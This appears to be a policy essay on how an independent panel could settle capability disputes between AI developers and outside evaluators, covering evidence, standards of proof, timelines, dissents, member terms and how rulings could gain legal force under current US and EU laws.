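A developer's refusal to hand over logs is stronger evidence against it when developers with harmless logs rarely refuse. Suppose a developer with damaging logs would withhold them 60% of the time, and one with harmless logs would withhold them 20% of the time to protect its trade secrets. If the panel initially thought the logs equally likely to be damaging or harmless, a refusal would raise the chance that they were damaging to 75%. If cleared panel members and a sealed annex reduced the 20% rate to 5% and the 60% rate stayed the same, a refusal would raise that chance to 92%. The panel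 is therefore justified in drawing a strong inference from a refusal only after it has offered good protection for trade secrets.

When one side withholds evidence, the panel should infer only the fact that the evidence would have shown. If the developer withholds logs of its elicitation, the panel can assume that its elicitation was weak, but not that the model is dangerous. If an evaluator won't show its tasks to the developer's cleared expert, the panel could likewise assume that the tasks overlapped with its training examples. The panel should not draw an inference against either side for obeying a law that forbids disclosure.

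### Employees who talk to evaluators

Some evidence exists only in staff members' memories. An engineer may know that the developer stopped an elicitation run as soon as the score neared the threshold. Whether the engineer tells anyone may depend on what has happened to colleagues who spoke to evaluators.

OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over what it called a "breach of trust", the Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and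 that he was told the problem was how he had done it. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company needs to be able to discipline someone who mishandles secrets, even if they went to a trusted evaluator. But if the rules for talking to evaluators are unclear, careful employees will say nothing, and the company can choose which breaches to punish.

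OpenAI's later terms with Apollo bar the assessor from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and junior employees' misunderstandings, but it also gives OpenAI some control over inconvenient testimony that nobody else can confirm.

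A panel could avoid much of this uncertainty by naming one secure channel. Developers and evaluators that accept its authority would promise in advance not to punish anyone who uses the channel honestly, and would release them from confidentiality agreements for that purpose. The panel's rules would not protect an employee who sent the same files to a personal account or a journalist. The promise should cover evaluators' staff too, because someone at an evaluator may know that a colleague tuned a method on the test tasks.

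The panel would know who the witness was, but could hide the name from the employer if the witness had reason to fear retaliation. The employer would then find it harder to show that the witness had a grudge or had misread a log, so an anonymous statement should never decide a case alone. The panel could use it to work out which documents to ask for, and if the employer refused to produce them, could infer that they would have hurt its case.

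A private panel cannot give anyone their job back. California's SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it does not cover reports to outside evaluators. A legislature that set up a panel could extend the protection to reports made to the panel and to accredited evaluators.

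### How sure the panel must be

Suppose the model succeeds on 88 of the 160 tasks in the retest, or 55%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 63%, so the true rate could be below the 50% threshold. The panel needs a rule for how much uncertainty it will accept.

The panel can start by turning the result into a probability. This requires a prior, which is an assumption about how likely each success rate was before the retest. A flat prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After 88 successes and 72 failures, the updated probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters 89 and 73. About 90% of this distribution lies above the 50% threshold, so there is about a 90% chance that the true rate exceeds it. The evaluator's original result of 22 successes in 40 attempts would have given a 73% chance.

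The panel can make two kinds of mistake. In a false alarm, it treats the threshold as crossed when it has not been, and the developer adds safeguards or delays a release for nothing. Call the cost of that *F*. In a miss, it treats the model as below the threshold when it is above, and people may be harmed. Call that cost *M*. If *P* is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, then treating it as crossed has an expected cost of (1 − *P*) × *F*, and treating it as not crossed has an expected cost of *P* × *M*. The first is smaller when

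(1 − *P*) × *F* < *P* × *M*,

which rearranges to

*P* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%, the "more likely than not" standard that courts in many countries use in civil cases. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. A 95% standard makes sense only if a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss. The table shows how many successes each standard would require in the retest.

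| Standard | Relative cost | Successes needed out of 160 | Ruling on 88 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% | A miss costs 9 times as much | 72 | Crossed |
| More than 50% | Equal | 81 | Crossed |
| More than 95% | A false alarm costs 19 times as much | 91 | Not crossed |

Scientists often use a 95% standard before they announce a discovery. A panel of scientists might adopt it out of habit, but it would be hard to defend in a dispute over a dangerous capability.

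The developer has a serious objection to the formula because *M* is speculative. The developer can document the sales lost to a delay, but nobody can put a price on a cyberattack that has not happened and might happen anyway with a different tool. If the evaluator can claim that a miss would cost a thousand times more than a false alarm, the cut-off falls to about 0.1%, and hardly any capable model could be cleared.

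In the invented case, the panel does not need to know *M*. With a 90% chance that the model has crossed, it should rule for the evaluator unless a false alarm would do more than nine times as much harm as a miss. The developer would struggle to argue that. The objection has more force when the evidence is weaker. If the model had succeeded on only 74 tasks, the chance would be about 17%, and the ruling would depend on whether a miss was at least five times as harmful as a false alarm.

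Leaving *M* out would not be neutral either, because the panel would count only the losses a company can document and ignore harm to strangers. The ratio of *M* to *F* is a judgement about acceptable risk, so a law or the developer's own framework should set it before any dispute begins. Where neither does, the panel could use "more likely than not" as its standard of proof and publish its probability, so that anyone who weighs the two mistakes differently can see whether the ruling would change.

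*F* also depends on what the ruling requires. Extra monitoring of users might cost the developer little, while halting development could cost billions and keep a useful tool from people who defend networks. The same 90% could therefore justify requiring extra monitoring but not a halt to development.

The developer might also object to the flat prior. If the panel gave the developer's original 12 out of 40 the same weight per trial as the retest, the combined score would be 100 out of 200, and the chance that the true rate exceeds the threshold would be exactly 50%. Counting the evaluator's 22 out of 40 instead would raise that chance to 92%. The panel has good reason to ignore both earlier tests, because they had faults that the retest was meant to correct. But it should decide this before the retest, when nobody knows which choice will help which side.

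Like the earlier confidence intervals, the 90% figure makes no allowance for weak elicitation, so the true chance could be higher.

### Three weeks instead of four years

ICSID arbitrations take almost four years on average, but other arbitrations are much faster. Several institutions appoint an emergency arbitrator when a party cannot wait for a full tribunal. The Stockholm Chamber of Commerce aims to appoint one within 24 hours and have a decision within five days after that. The International Chamber of Commerce gives the arbitrator 15 days to decide after receiving the file. These arbitrators order only temporary measures, such as stopping a sale, and the full tribunal can change the order later.

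The Court of Arbitration for Sport is faster still. Since 1996 it has sent a temporary division to the Olympic Games, where a panel of three normally has to rule within 24 hours of an application. The division's president, rather than the parties, picks the panel from a special list of arbitrators who are already on hand.

Panels can decide that quickly partly because the question is often narrow, such as whether an athlete may compete tomorrow. In February 2022, an emergency panel in Beijing let the figure skater Kamila Valieva compete despite a positive drug test, but it decided only whether she could skate while her case was pending. In January 2024, the court ruled that she had broken the doping rules and disqualified her results.

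A capability dispute needs both kinds of decision. The panel would have to decide within a day whether release must wait, and within a few weeks whether the model has crossed the threshold. The retest would take up much of those weeks. A possible timetable for the invented case follows.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The evaluator files its claim, both sides lodge fingerprints of their files, and the registrar draws names |
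| 1 | A judge decides whether release must wait |
| 4 | The panel is complete and receives both sides' full files |
| 7 | The chair fixes the questions and the method for the retest |
| 8–13 | The laboratory prepares and runs the retest |
| 15 | Hearing |
| 17 | Both sides receive a draft of the factual findings |
| 19 | Both sides send corrections |
| 21 | Ruling |

This schedule is tight but plausible, since AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days. It depends on having a roster, replacement members and an outside laboratory ready before the dispute begins. A dispute over wording could skip the retest and finish in about two weeks. A dispute over biological weapons might take months if it required laboratory work with human volunteers.

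Short deadlines favour the side with more staff. A developer could deliver thousands of transcripts on day 4 and leave a small evaluator three days to read them. The chair should be able to limit the size of each side's filing, and the panel's technical advisers could help both sides find the relevant material. An evaluator could also put a developer under time pressure by spending months preparing a claim and filing it the day before a launch. Evaluators should have to file promptly once they have a result, or lose the chance to delay the release.

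### Whether release waits

The judge who hears challenges to panel members could decide case by case whether a claim should delay a model's release, using written submissions and a technical adviser. If every claim automatically delayed a release, an evaluator could hold up any model by filing one, and a rival developer might pay someone to do so. Without any delays, the developer could launch on day 2 of the case, and the panel would then be ruling on a model that millions of people were already using.

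The same formula applies, but *F* and *M* now cover only the three weeks until the ruling. On day 1, the judge would have the two original results. If the evaluator's test looked sound, its 73% would justify a delay unless a needless three-week delay would be nearly three times as bad as three weeks of unsafe release. If the developer could already show that the evaluator had trained on some of the test tasks, the judge should give that result less weight.

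The developer should also be able to avoid the delay by releasing the model immediately with the safeguards it would need if the developer lost the case. A false alarm would then mean a few weeks of unnecessary safeguards, and a miss would do much less harm. This works for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, where the developer can tighten or withdraw access at any time. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, users can strip out the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies, so publication should wait for the ruling if the claim is serious.

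Any delay should end on day 21 even if the panel is late, unless the developer caused the lateness. Without this limit, a slow panel would harm the developer, and an evaluator with a weak case would have a reason to prolong the case.

Many disputes will concern models that are already in use. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators working inside developers publish detailed reports at least quarterly, so a report may criticise a model released weeks earlier. The judge would have to decide whether the developer should add safeguards until the ruling. Adding them would disrupt existing customers more than a late launch would. Delaying public release also doesn't restrict a developer's own use of a model, which METR has argued can be dangerous before any release. The judge could instead limit which staff and automated systems may run the model internally.

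## Handling dissents and reappointment

When the panel in the invented case rules on day 21, its technical members may disagree about whether the model has crossed the threshold. Investment arbitrators who disagree with the majority can publish a signed dissent. Researchers have studied whether these dissents show honest disagreement or loyalty to the side that appointed the dissenter, and whether that side later rewards the dissenter with more work.

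### Who dissents, and for whom

For a study completed in 2009, van den Berg read about 150 published decisions by investment tribunals on which each side had appointed one member. In 34 cases, or 22%, a nominee had written a separate opinion. *Charles Brower's problem with 100 per cent* (van den Berg, 2015) stresses that all 34 opinions came from the nominee of the side that had lost, at least in part. Van den Berg worried that parties now expected their nominee to dissent after a defeat, and called for a moratorium on dissents by nominees until the field had dealt with the problem, perhaps by selecting arbitrators from a list instead.

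Brower and Rosenberg objected that dissents were rare, since 78% of cases had none. By the same method, the dissent rate for 2010 was only 12%, compared with 62% at the US Supreme Court and 36% at the High Court of Australia. They also attributed the pattern to nominees sharing the outlook of the parties who choose them.

Van den Berg replied that supreme courts are a poor comparison because litigants don't choose the judges. In commercial arbitration, where parties often do choose, the dissent rate was about 8%. A shared outlook might explain some of the dissents, but van den Berg doubted that it could explain all of them. Some dissents were also over minor points. In *Salini v. Jordan*, the tribunal divided certain costs equally, and Jordan's nominee wrote separately that the investors should pay two-thirds. Van den Berg thinks that an arbitrator who loses an argument like this should accept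 the result.

Both sides had a personal stake in the argument. Brower has written ten dissents by Peinhardt and Miller's count, more than anyone else in their data. Van den Berg chaired the tribunal in *Thunderbird v. Mexico*, and Brower and Rosenberg cite the dissent in that case as influential.

Part of the pattern is unavoidable, because a dissent about who should win favours the loser by definition. The puzzle is why the loser's own nominee always wrote it. Suppose each nominee votes for the appointing side on a close question with probability *q*. If both nominees vote for their own sides, the chair's vote leaves the loser's nominee in the minority. The winner's nominee ends up alone only if both vote against their own sides. The share of nominees' dissents that come from the losing side is therefore

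*q*² / (*q*² + (1 − *q*)²).

If *q* is 70%, as in the earlier example of a well-chosen nominee, the share is 84%, and a run of 34 out of 34 would happen only about 0.3% of the time. If *q* is 80%, the share is 94% and the run would happen 13% of the time. Brower and Rosenberg's explanation can therefore work only if nominees back their own side on roughly four in five close questions. That is a heavy slant, whether it comes from selection or from the affiliation effect. The calculation assumes that members vote independently and that every outvoted nominee publishes a dissent.

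Later studies found the same tendency. Gáspár-Szilágyi and Létourneau-Tremblay, in *A question of impartiality*, examined 117 dissents by 87 arbitrators. They found a significant link between the number of dissents and appointment by the losing party, but none with the arbitrator's nationality or gender, or with whether an investor or a state had made the appointment.

Peinhardt and Miller's figures are less extreme than van den Berg's. They judged which side each dissent favoured on balance. First dissents by investors' nominees favoured investors 70% of the time, and those by states' nominees favoured states 76% of the time. In the formula above, these figures correspond to nominees who back their own side on 60% to 64% of close questions. Peinhardt and Miller suggest their results may differ from van den Berg's because they studied other cases or classified the opinions differently.

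Arbitrators' legal training might also explain why some of them dissent. Mosk and Ginsburg's *Dissenting Opinions in International Arbitration* (1999) describes how courts in the civil-law tradition, which began in continental Europe, have typically issued a single judgment without revealing any disagreement. Dissents are more familiar in common-law countries such as the United States. If training were the main cause, common-law arbitrators should dissent more often. But Kapeliuk found no significant relationship between dissent and legal background, according to Peinhardt and Miller. Her result makes it more likely that arbitrators' ties to the parties that nominated them influence dissent.

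### What follows a first dissent

Arbitrators and researchers disagree about whether dissenting helps an arbitrator's career. Several experienced arbitrators believe that obvious partisans lose influence with their colleagues, which would give parties a reason to avoid people who dissent. Strezhnev argued instead that parties reappoint people who have advocated forcefully for their side. Reappointment is lucrative. Puig found that ICSID arbitrators earned an average of $200,000 per case.

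Peinhardt and Miller followed the careers of 472 arbitrators through 4,472 appointments as arbitrators, lawyers or expert witnesses, in cases decided by 2022. About 14% of the cases had a dissent. The rate fell sharply for cases begun in 2016 or later, perhaps partly because cases with dissents take longer and some had not finished. Most arbitrators never dissented, 68 dissented once, and 15 dissented more than once. Peinhardt and Miller looked only at what followed a first dissent, because they thought the parties would learn less from later ones.

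They used a multinomial logit, a model for outcomes that fall into several categories. Here the categories are the six roles that a person could have in a case. The model gives each role *j* a score, *s*ⱼ, which is a weighted sum of facts about the person and the case. It then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%:

*P*(*j*) = exp(*s*ⱼ) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*₆)).

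The main variable is whether the appointment came after the person's first dissent. The model also controls for gender, academic and government posts, the wealth of the person's home country, the arbitration rules and the year. The table shows how the probability of each role changes after a first dissent.

| Role in a later case | Change in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
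| Arbitrator appointed by a state | +28 | 13 to 42 |
| Arbitrator appointed by an investor | +11 | 1 to 22 |
| Chair | −17 | −23 to −10 |
| Lawyer for an investor | −10 | −14 to −6 |
| Lawyer for a state | −8 | −14 to −2 |
| Expert witness | −4 | −6 to −1 |

The direction of the dissent mattered too. The probability of appointment by an investor was 19 points higher after a dissent that favoured the investor, and the probability of appointment by a state was 27 points higher after one that favoured the state. Peinhardt and Miller consider this the best evidence so far that dissents signal an arbitrator's leanings. The lower chance of serving as chair fits that explanation, because a chair usually has to be acceptable to both sides.

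### Why these are correlations

Peinhardt and Miller say their results are correlations and do not strictly show cause and effect. The appointments came after the dissents, as their theory predicts, but the parties may have been responding to something else. Some arbitrators, including Brower (associated with investors) and Brigitte Stern (associated with states), probably had well-known leanings before they first dissented. Peinhardt and Miller also cannot separate the effect of a dissent's content from the effects of the arbitrator's reputation or the strategies of the law firms that choose arbitrators.

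"Reappointment" is also a slightly misleading word for what the model measures. The model covers only appointments that happened and estimates which role each one was for, so the six changes in the table add up to zero. An arbitrator who dissented, lost all work as a lawyer and received no extra appointments as an arbitrator would still seem more likely to be an arbitrator in later cases. The results show that the mix of work changes after a dissent, but not that the total amount of work grows.

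Ordinary career progression could produce some of the same change. Suppose a lawyer represents clients in six cases, then serves as a party-appointed arbitrator in six more and dissents in the second of those. The lawyer was an arbitrator in two of the eight cases (25%) up to and including the dissent, and in all four cases after it. The dissent may have made no difference, since the lawyer was already changing jobs. The model controls for the calendar year but not for the stage of a person's career.

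A better test would compare nominees with similar records whose sides lost, some of whom dissented and some of whom didn't. Until someone does this, the evidence supports only the conclusion that parties go on appointing people who have dissented in their favour. Nobody has shown how many of those appointments result from the dissent.

A designer of AI panels can act on that conclusion without knowing the size of the effect. If parties choose panelists and can read their dissents, a member may be tempted to dissent for the wrong reasons. Taking the choice away from the parties may not remove that temptation completely. Peinhardt and Miller cite research showing that US appeals judges who are auditioning for the Supreme Court dissent more often, although the litigants in their cases have no say in promotions.

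### What the public would lose without dissents

Dissents can also improve decisions. Brower and Rosenberg argue that the prospect of a dissent encourages members to talk to each other, and that a draft dissent forces the majority to address the hardest problems in its reasoning. The losing side may also accept a ruling more easily if it can see that somebody took its arguments seriously.

Van den Berg says this often fails in practice. Some dissenters take months to circulate a draft. Others circulate a draft, wait for the majority to revise its decision in response, and then publish an entirely different dissent, which the majority appears to have ignored. In *Siemens v. Argentina*, the tribunal issued an award it called unanimous, and two weeks later one member issued a dissent on costs and the choice of a damages expert. These are good reasons for a deadline. An AI panel could require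 dissenters to show colleagues the full text by day 19, when the parties send their corrections, and could refuse to publish any argument added after that.

Martinez-Fraga and Samra (2012), in *A Defense of Dissents in Investment Arbitration*, see dissents as a form of transparency. They quote Charles Evans Hughes, a chief justice of the United States, who warned against "unanimity which is merely formal" and hides strong disagreement. They also argue that a divided court need not have less authority, since the US Supreme Court has gained power in periods of both unanimity and open disagreement.

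Research is mixed on whether dissents weaken a court's authority. In *The Road Not Taken*, Dunoff and Pollack (2022) compared the UN's International Court of Justice, the EU's European Court of Justice and the separate European Court of Human Rights. They found that dissents by themselves had little systematic effect on a court's legitimacy, but patterns of dissent that suggested bias did. By contrast, Peinhardt and Miller cite research by Naurin and Stiansen suggesting that governments may be less likely to comply with a human rights ruling if the judges were divided. A developer or evaluator that lost by two votes to one would quote the dissenter.

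The case for showing disagreement is stronger in capability disputes than in law. Mosk and Ginsburg explain that the civil-law tradition treated legal questions like scientific ones, with a single answer that a court could find by applying the right principles, which was a reason for the court to issue a single opinion without dissents. But scientists studying a new subject often disagree, and they publish their disagreements so that others can test them. The methods for measuring what AI models can do are new, and a unanimous ruling that hid a real dispute about elicitation would mislead the next developer, evaluator or panel that relied on it.

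Hughes described a dissent as an appeal to "the intelligence of a future day". In law, that day may be decades away, and Dunoff and Pollack found little evidence that recent dissents at the three courts became the basis for later majority rulings. In an AI dispute, it could come within weeks, because somebody can run another test. A dissenter should therefore have to name a result that would change their mind. For example, a member who thinks the retest's 160 tasks were too similar to published exercises could say how many tasks based on unpublished flaws the model would have to complete.

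### The judicial trilemma

If votes are public, a member who wants another term has a reason to please whoever controls reappointment. Dunoff and Pollack call this conflict the "judicial trilemma". They argue that an international court can maximise at most two of three things: the independence of its judges, their accountability through reappointment or re-election, and the public's ability to see how each one voted.

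Judges on the European Court of Justice serve renewable six-year terms, but the court publishes a single judgment and keeps the votes secret, so a government cannot easily punish a judge for a particular vote. The European Court of Human Rights allows signed dissents, but its judges now serve one nine-year term and cannot be reappointed. Previously they could seek another term, and in 1998 Bulgaria declined to renominate a judge who had joined a unanimous ruling against it the year before. The timing does not prove that the ruling was the reason, but such a case could make judges worry about ruling against their governments.

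Anonymity does not always protect judges from retaliation. Members of the WTO's Appellate Body served four-year terms that governments could renew once, and any dissents were anonymous. Yet in 2016 the United States blocked a second term for the South Korean member, Seung Wha Chang, because it objected to rulings he had helped make.

Investment arbitration has both visible votes and accountability to the people who make appointments, so the trilemma implies that it should have the least independence. Its accountability is also odd, because arbitrators answer to the parties whose disputes they decide. There is no reason to copy this in a panel for AI disputes. Panel members should be accountable to the public through published reasons and the power to remove anyone who breaks the rules, neither of which requires a developer or evaluator to decide who serves again.

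### Four rules for an AI panel

A ban on dissents would be the simplest rule. Members could argue freely in private, and neither side would learn whose vote to reward or punish. Van den Berg's moratorium would have had much the same effect on party-appointed arbitrators. But a regulator deciding how cautious to be about a model could not tell a two-to-one ruling from a unanimous one.

The panel could publish dissents without naming their authors. This works better on a large court than on a panel with three technical members from a small field. If only one of them has written that evaluators train too close to the test, readers will know who wrote a dissent that makes the same point. The chair could rewrite dissents in a neutral style, but the argument would often still identify its author.

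Signed dissents would let outsiders check whether a member always favoured the same kind of party. To avoid rewarding loyalty, each member would serve one non-renewable term and the registrar would assign cases by random draw, so members could not get more work from the panel by dissenting. A dissent could still impress a future employer, so members also need the two-year ban on taking jobs or grants from either side.

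Even a signed dissent is a poor measure of scientific disagreement, because it records only whether a member thinks the standard of proof has been met. Suppose the three technical members put the chance that the model has crossed the threshold at 92%, 85% and 40%. The table shows what they would decide under each standard of proof discussed earlier.

| Standard for treating the threshold as crossed | Members who say it is crossed | Result |
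|---|---|---|
| More than 10% | 3 of 3 | Crossed, no dissent |
| More than 50% | 2 of 3 | Crossed, one dissent |
| More than 95% | 0 of 3 | Not crossed, no dissent |

The members disagree by the same amount in every row, but a dissent appears only in the second. If the panel published each member's probability, readers would see the disagreement in all three rows. They could also tell a member who barely agreed with the majority from one who was nearly certain.

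The panel should combine its members' probabilities by taking the median, the middle value, because averaging gives members a reason to exaggerate. The average here is 72%, but the member at 40% could pull it down to 59% by saying 0%. The median would stay at 85%. With three members, comparing the median with the standard of proof always gives the same ruling as a majority vote. A member who misstates a probability either leaves the median where it was or moves it further from their own honest view.

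A disloyal or timid member could still report a percentage they don't believe, and a shift from 85% to 60% is harder to notice than a surprising vote. Attaching names to the percentages helps, because a member who consistently gave lower ones than colleagues when developers stood to lose would stand out after enough cases. A figure such as 85% can also look more exact than it is, so each member should briefly explain the basis for it.

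A panel with legal authority should publish each member's probability estimate with their name and reasons, and appoint every member for a single non-renewable term. Publishing the estimates keeps scientific disagreement visible, and the single term prevents either side from rewarding loyalty with reappointment. Probabilities suit factual questions, but if members disagree about what a safety framework's wording requires, the minority should publish an ordinary signed dissent.

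A voluntary panel with party-appointed members needs a different rule, because named probabilities would show each party how loyal its nominee had been. The panel could publish the probabilities and reasons without names, and the registrar could release each member's name once that member had left for good. Until then, the parties would sometimes guess correctly which member gave which probability. Barring members from accepting a second nomination from the same party would make the guess less useful, though another developer or evaluator with similar interests could still nominate them.

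### How long members should serve

A long term gives members time to learn how to judge cases and makes them less anxious about their next job. But a member who joined the roster nine years ago might know little about current elicitation methods. Four years is a reasonable compromise. If a quarter of the places came up for appointment each year, the roster would always have some members with recent experience and some who had heard several cases.

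Limiting members to a single term uses up the supply of eligible experts. A roster of 30 people serving four years each would need seven or eight new members a year. The 12-person roster for biological disputes described earlier would need three a year, or 60 over two decades, from a field that might employ only about 120 people now. A six-year term would reduce this to two a year, so it may be better for biology if members receive regular training to stay up to date.

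Former members could return after several years away if there were still too few people. If a committee chose which of them to invite back, members would again have a reason to vote in ways that pleased it. The registrar could instead draw returning members by lot from everyone who had completed a term without breaking the rules, so no vote could improve a member's chances.

Developers and evaluators could both object that single terms protect bad members as well as honest ones. A member who misunderstands statistics would stay for four years, and neither side could vote them out. The judge who hears challenges should be able to remove a member for serious incompetence, on evidence such as repeated factual errors that colleagues had to correct. The judge should never remove a member merely for giving an unpopular probability or for having a long record of disagreeing with the majority.

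## Giving rulings legal force and allowing appeals

In the invented case, the panel rules on day 21 that the model has crossed the threshold. The developer has to add safeguards only if something such as a contract, an industry agreement or a statute obliges it to follow the ruling. Each of these would bind different people.

### Contracts and industry agreements

The contract that gives an evaluator access could require the evaluator and the developer to arbitrate their disputes. This would need no new legislation, and courts in most countries already enforce arbitrators' awards, including foreign ones under a 1958 treaty, the New York Convention. But the contract would bind only its signers. The Midas Project could not have used such a clause in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because it had no contract with OpenAI.

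Courts usually compensate for a breach of contract with money, but an evaluator loses almost no money when a developer ignores a ruling, so it would recover little. The contract should therefore say what each side must do if the panel rules against it. The developer might have to add named safeguards within a few days, and the evaluator might have to correct a finding that the panel rejected. Both could agree in advance that a court may order them to comply.

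A developer could give its promise to follow the panel's rulings more force by putting it in its published safety framework. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) allows a penalty of up to $1 million each time a large developer breaks its framework. New York and Illinois have similar rules, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Ignoring a ruling would then probably break the law in all three states.

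This route has two weaknesses. A $1 million penalty is small compared with the value of launching a frontier model on time. California and New York also let a developer change its framework up to 30 days before publishing the new text and a justification. A developer that had just lost a dispute could therefore delete the promise. The contract with the evaluator should require a year's notice before the developer can withdraw the promise.

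An industry agreement would bind many developers at once. Finance has a precedent in credit default swaps, which pay out if a company or government defaults. Since 2009, committees of dealers and investors have decided whether a default has happened. Traders agree in their standard contracts to accept the committees' decisions, so one decision settles the question for every contract on that borrower. If a committee can't reach an 80% majority, the question can go to three outside experts. Frontier developers could agree that a panel's reading of a common phrase, such as "many hardened systems", applies to every framework that uses it.

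Companies can leave an industry agreement, and some will never join. Rivals that agree to hold back products may also break competition law. A promise to obey an independent panel is easier to defend than an agreement on release dates, though the companies would still need legal advice.

The White House accord of September 2026 is a looser version of such an agreement. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due a month later. The commitments are voluntary, so an auditor's finding would bind a company only through its contract with the auditor. The standards could require each contract to include a clause on disputes.

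### What a regulator can hand over

A statute can bind developers that would never sign up voluntarily, but it usually gives a particular official the power to act. In 2004 a US appeals court held that federal agencies cannot let outside bodies make their decisions unless Congress allows it, though they may ask those bodies for facts and advice. The EU's top court has restricted the delegation of broad discretionary powers since 1958. Voters can hold a government responsible for its officials' choices, but a private panel does not answer to them.

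The power to fine is even harder to delegate in the United States. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury trial when the federal securities regulator seeks civil penalties. Developers facing fines from a federal panel might have the same right.

A panel can avoid most of these difficulties by deciding only what the model can do. The regulator would treat the finding as evidence and decide how to act on it. To stop officials from ignoring inconvenient findings, the statute could require them to accept each finding or explain in writing why they think it is wrong.

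A House discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, also separated findings from decisions. DLA Piper's *US Federal* describes private verifiers who would audit developers twice a year and report to the director of the government's AI testing centre. They could refer violations to federal and state attorneys general, and would have to do so when they found an imminent catastrophic risk. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws.

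### How current laws treat a disputed finding

The main state laws and the EU AI Act let developers contest official action, but none of them provides a neutral body to settle disagreements between a developer and an outside evaluator about a model's abilities.

| Law | Who decides on a penalty or restriction | What the developer can do | What an outside evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A court, if the Attorney General sues | Defend the lawsuit | Report a safety incident |
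| New York RAISE Act | A court, if the Attorney General sues | Defend the lawsuit | Report a safety incident |
| Illinois SB 315 | A court, if the Attorney General sues | Defend the lawsuit | Report a safety incident, or audit the developer if hired |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Respond to the Commission, then go to court | Try to persuade the EU's scientific panel to raise an alert |

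In the three states, a developer can dispute a finding in court only if the Attorney General sues first. An evaluator cannot sue under these laws. The New York State Senate text provides for an administrative hearing, but only over missing or false disclosure statements and a developer's unpaid fees.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original bill would have required large developers to hire outside auditors, but lawmakers removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The state office that administers the law can write implementing rules and consider extra reporting requirements. The office might be able to require developers to publish their disagreements with evaluators, but a panel that issues binding rulings would probably need a new law.

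Illinois is the first state to require outside audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. The annual audits begin in 2028. Under the text the Illinois General Assembly passed, the auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains any material deviation and recommends improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It can redact the report to protect, for example, trade secrets and security, but not because it disagrees with the auditor.

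The Illinois audit rules contain no procedure for contesting the auditor's conclusions. A developer can publish a rebuttal and hire a different auditor the next year, which might make auditors more cautious about criticising developers. An appeal to a panel would give the developer a better remedy for an unfair report and give the auditor some protection against losing the client over an accurate one.

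These laws could also make a panel's ruling useful as evidence. All three forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A developer that kept saying its model was below a threshold after a panel ruled otherwise would find it harder to rely on that exception.

The EU AI Act comes closer to a procedure for contesting a capability finding. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can reject the argument. It can also designate a model on its own initiative, in which case the developer must wait six months before asking the Commission to reconsider, and must give new reasons.

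Under Article 90 of the EU AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Commission when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then evaluate the model under Article 92, and can appoint independent experts to do so. Before it restricts a model, it must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond. But the Commission opens the case, chooses the testers and makes the decision, so a developer who distrusts it has to go to the EU courts, which often take more than a year. An evaluator outside the scientific panel cannot require the panel to issue an alert, however strong its evidence.

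### Anthropic's draft bill

Quartz (2026) reported in June that Anthropic wanted Congress to let the government stop or delay the release of models that could cause a catastrophe. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating. The bill would let the government stop the release or use of a model, but only with a court order.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the draft bill's conditions for suspending a model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would make its case to a federal judge in Washington, and no other department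 or official could suspend a model. Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defending the draft bill. Cimino says the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. He wants courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over dangerous workplaces, and accepts that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power. He also says the bill would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. This appears to conflict with the ban on suspensions by other departments, so the bill would need a clause stating which rule prevails.

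Anthropic has reason to want a judge involved, because the government forced it to withdraw two models in June. According to Bot Mutiny, officials made that decision during a rapid series of phone calls with the company's executives. Requiring the government to prove its case would protect other developers too.

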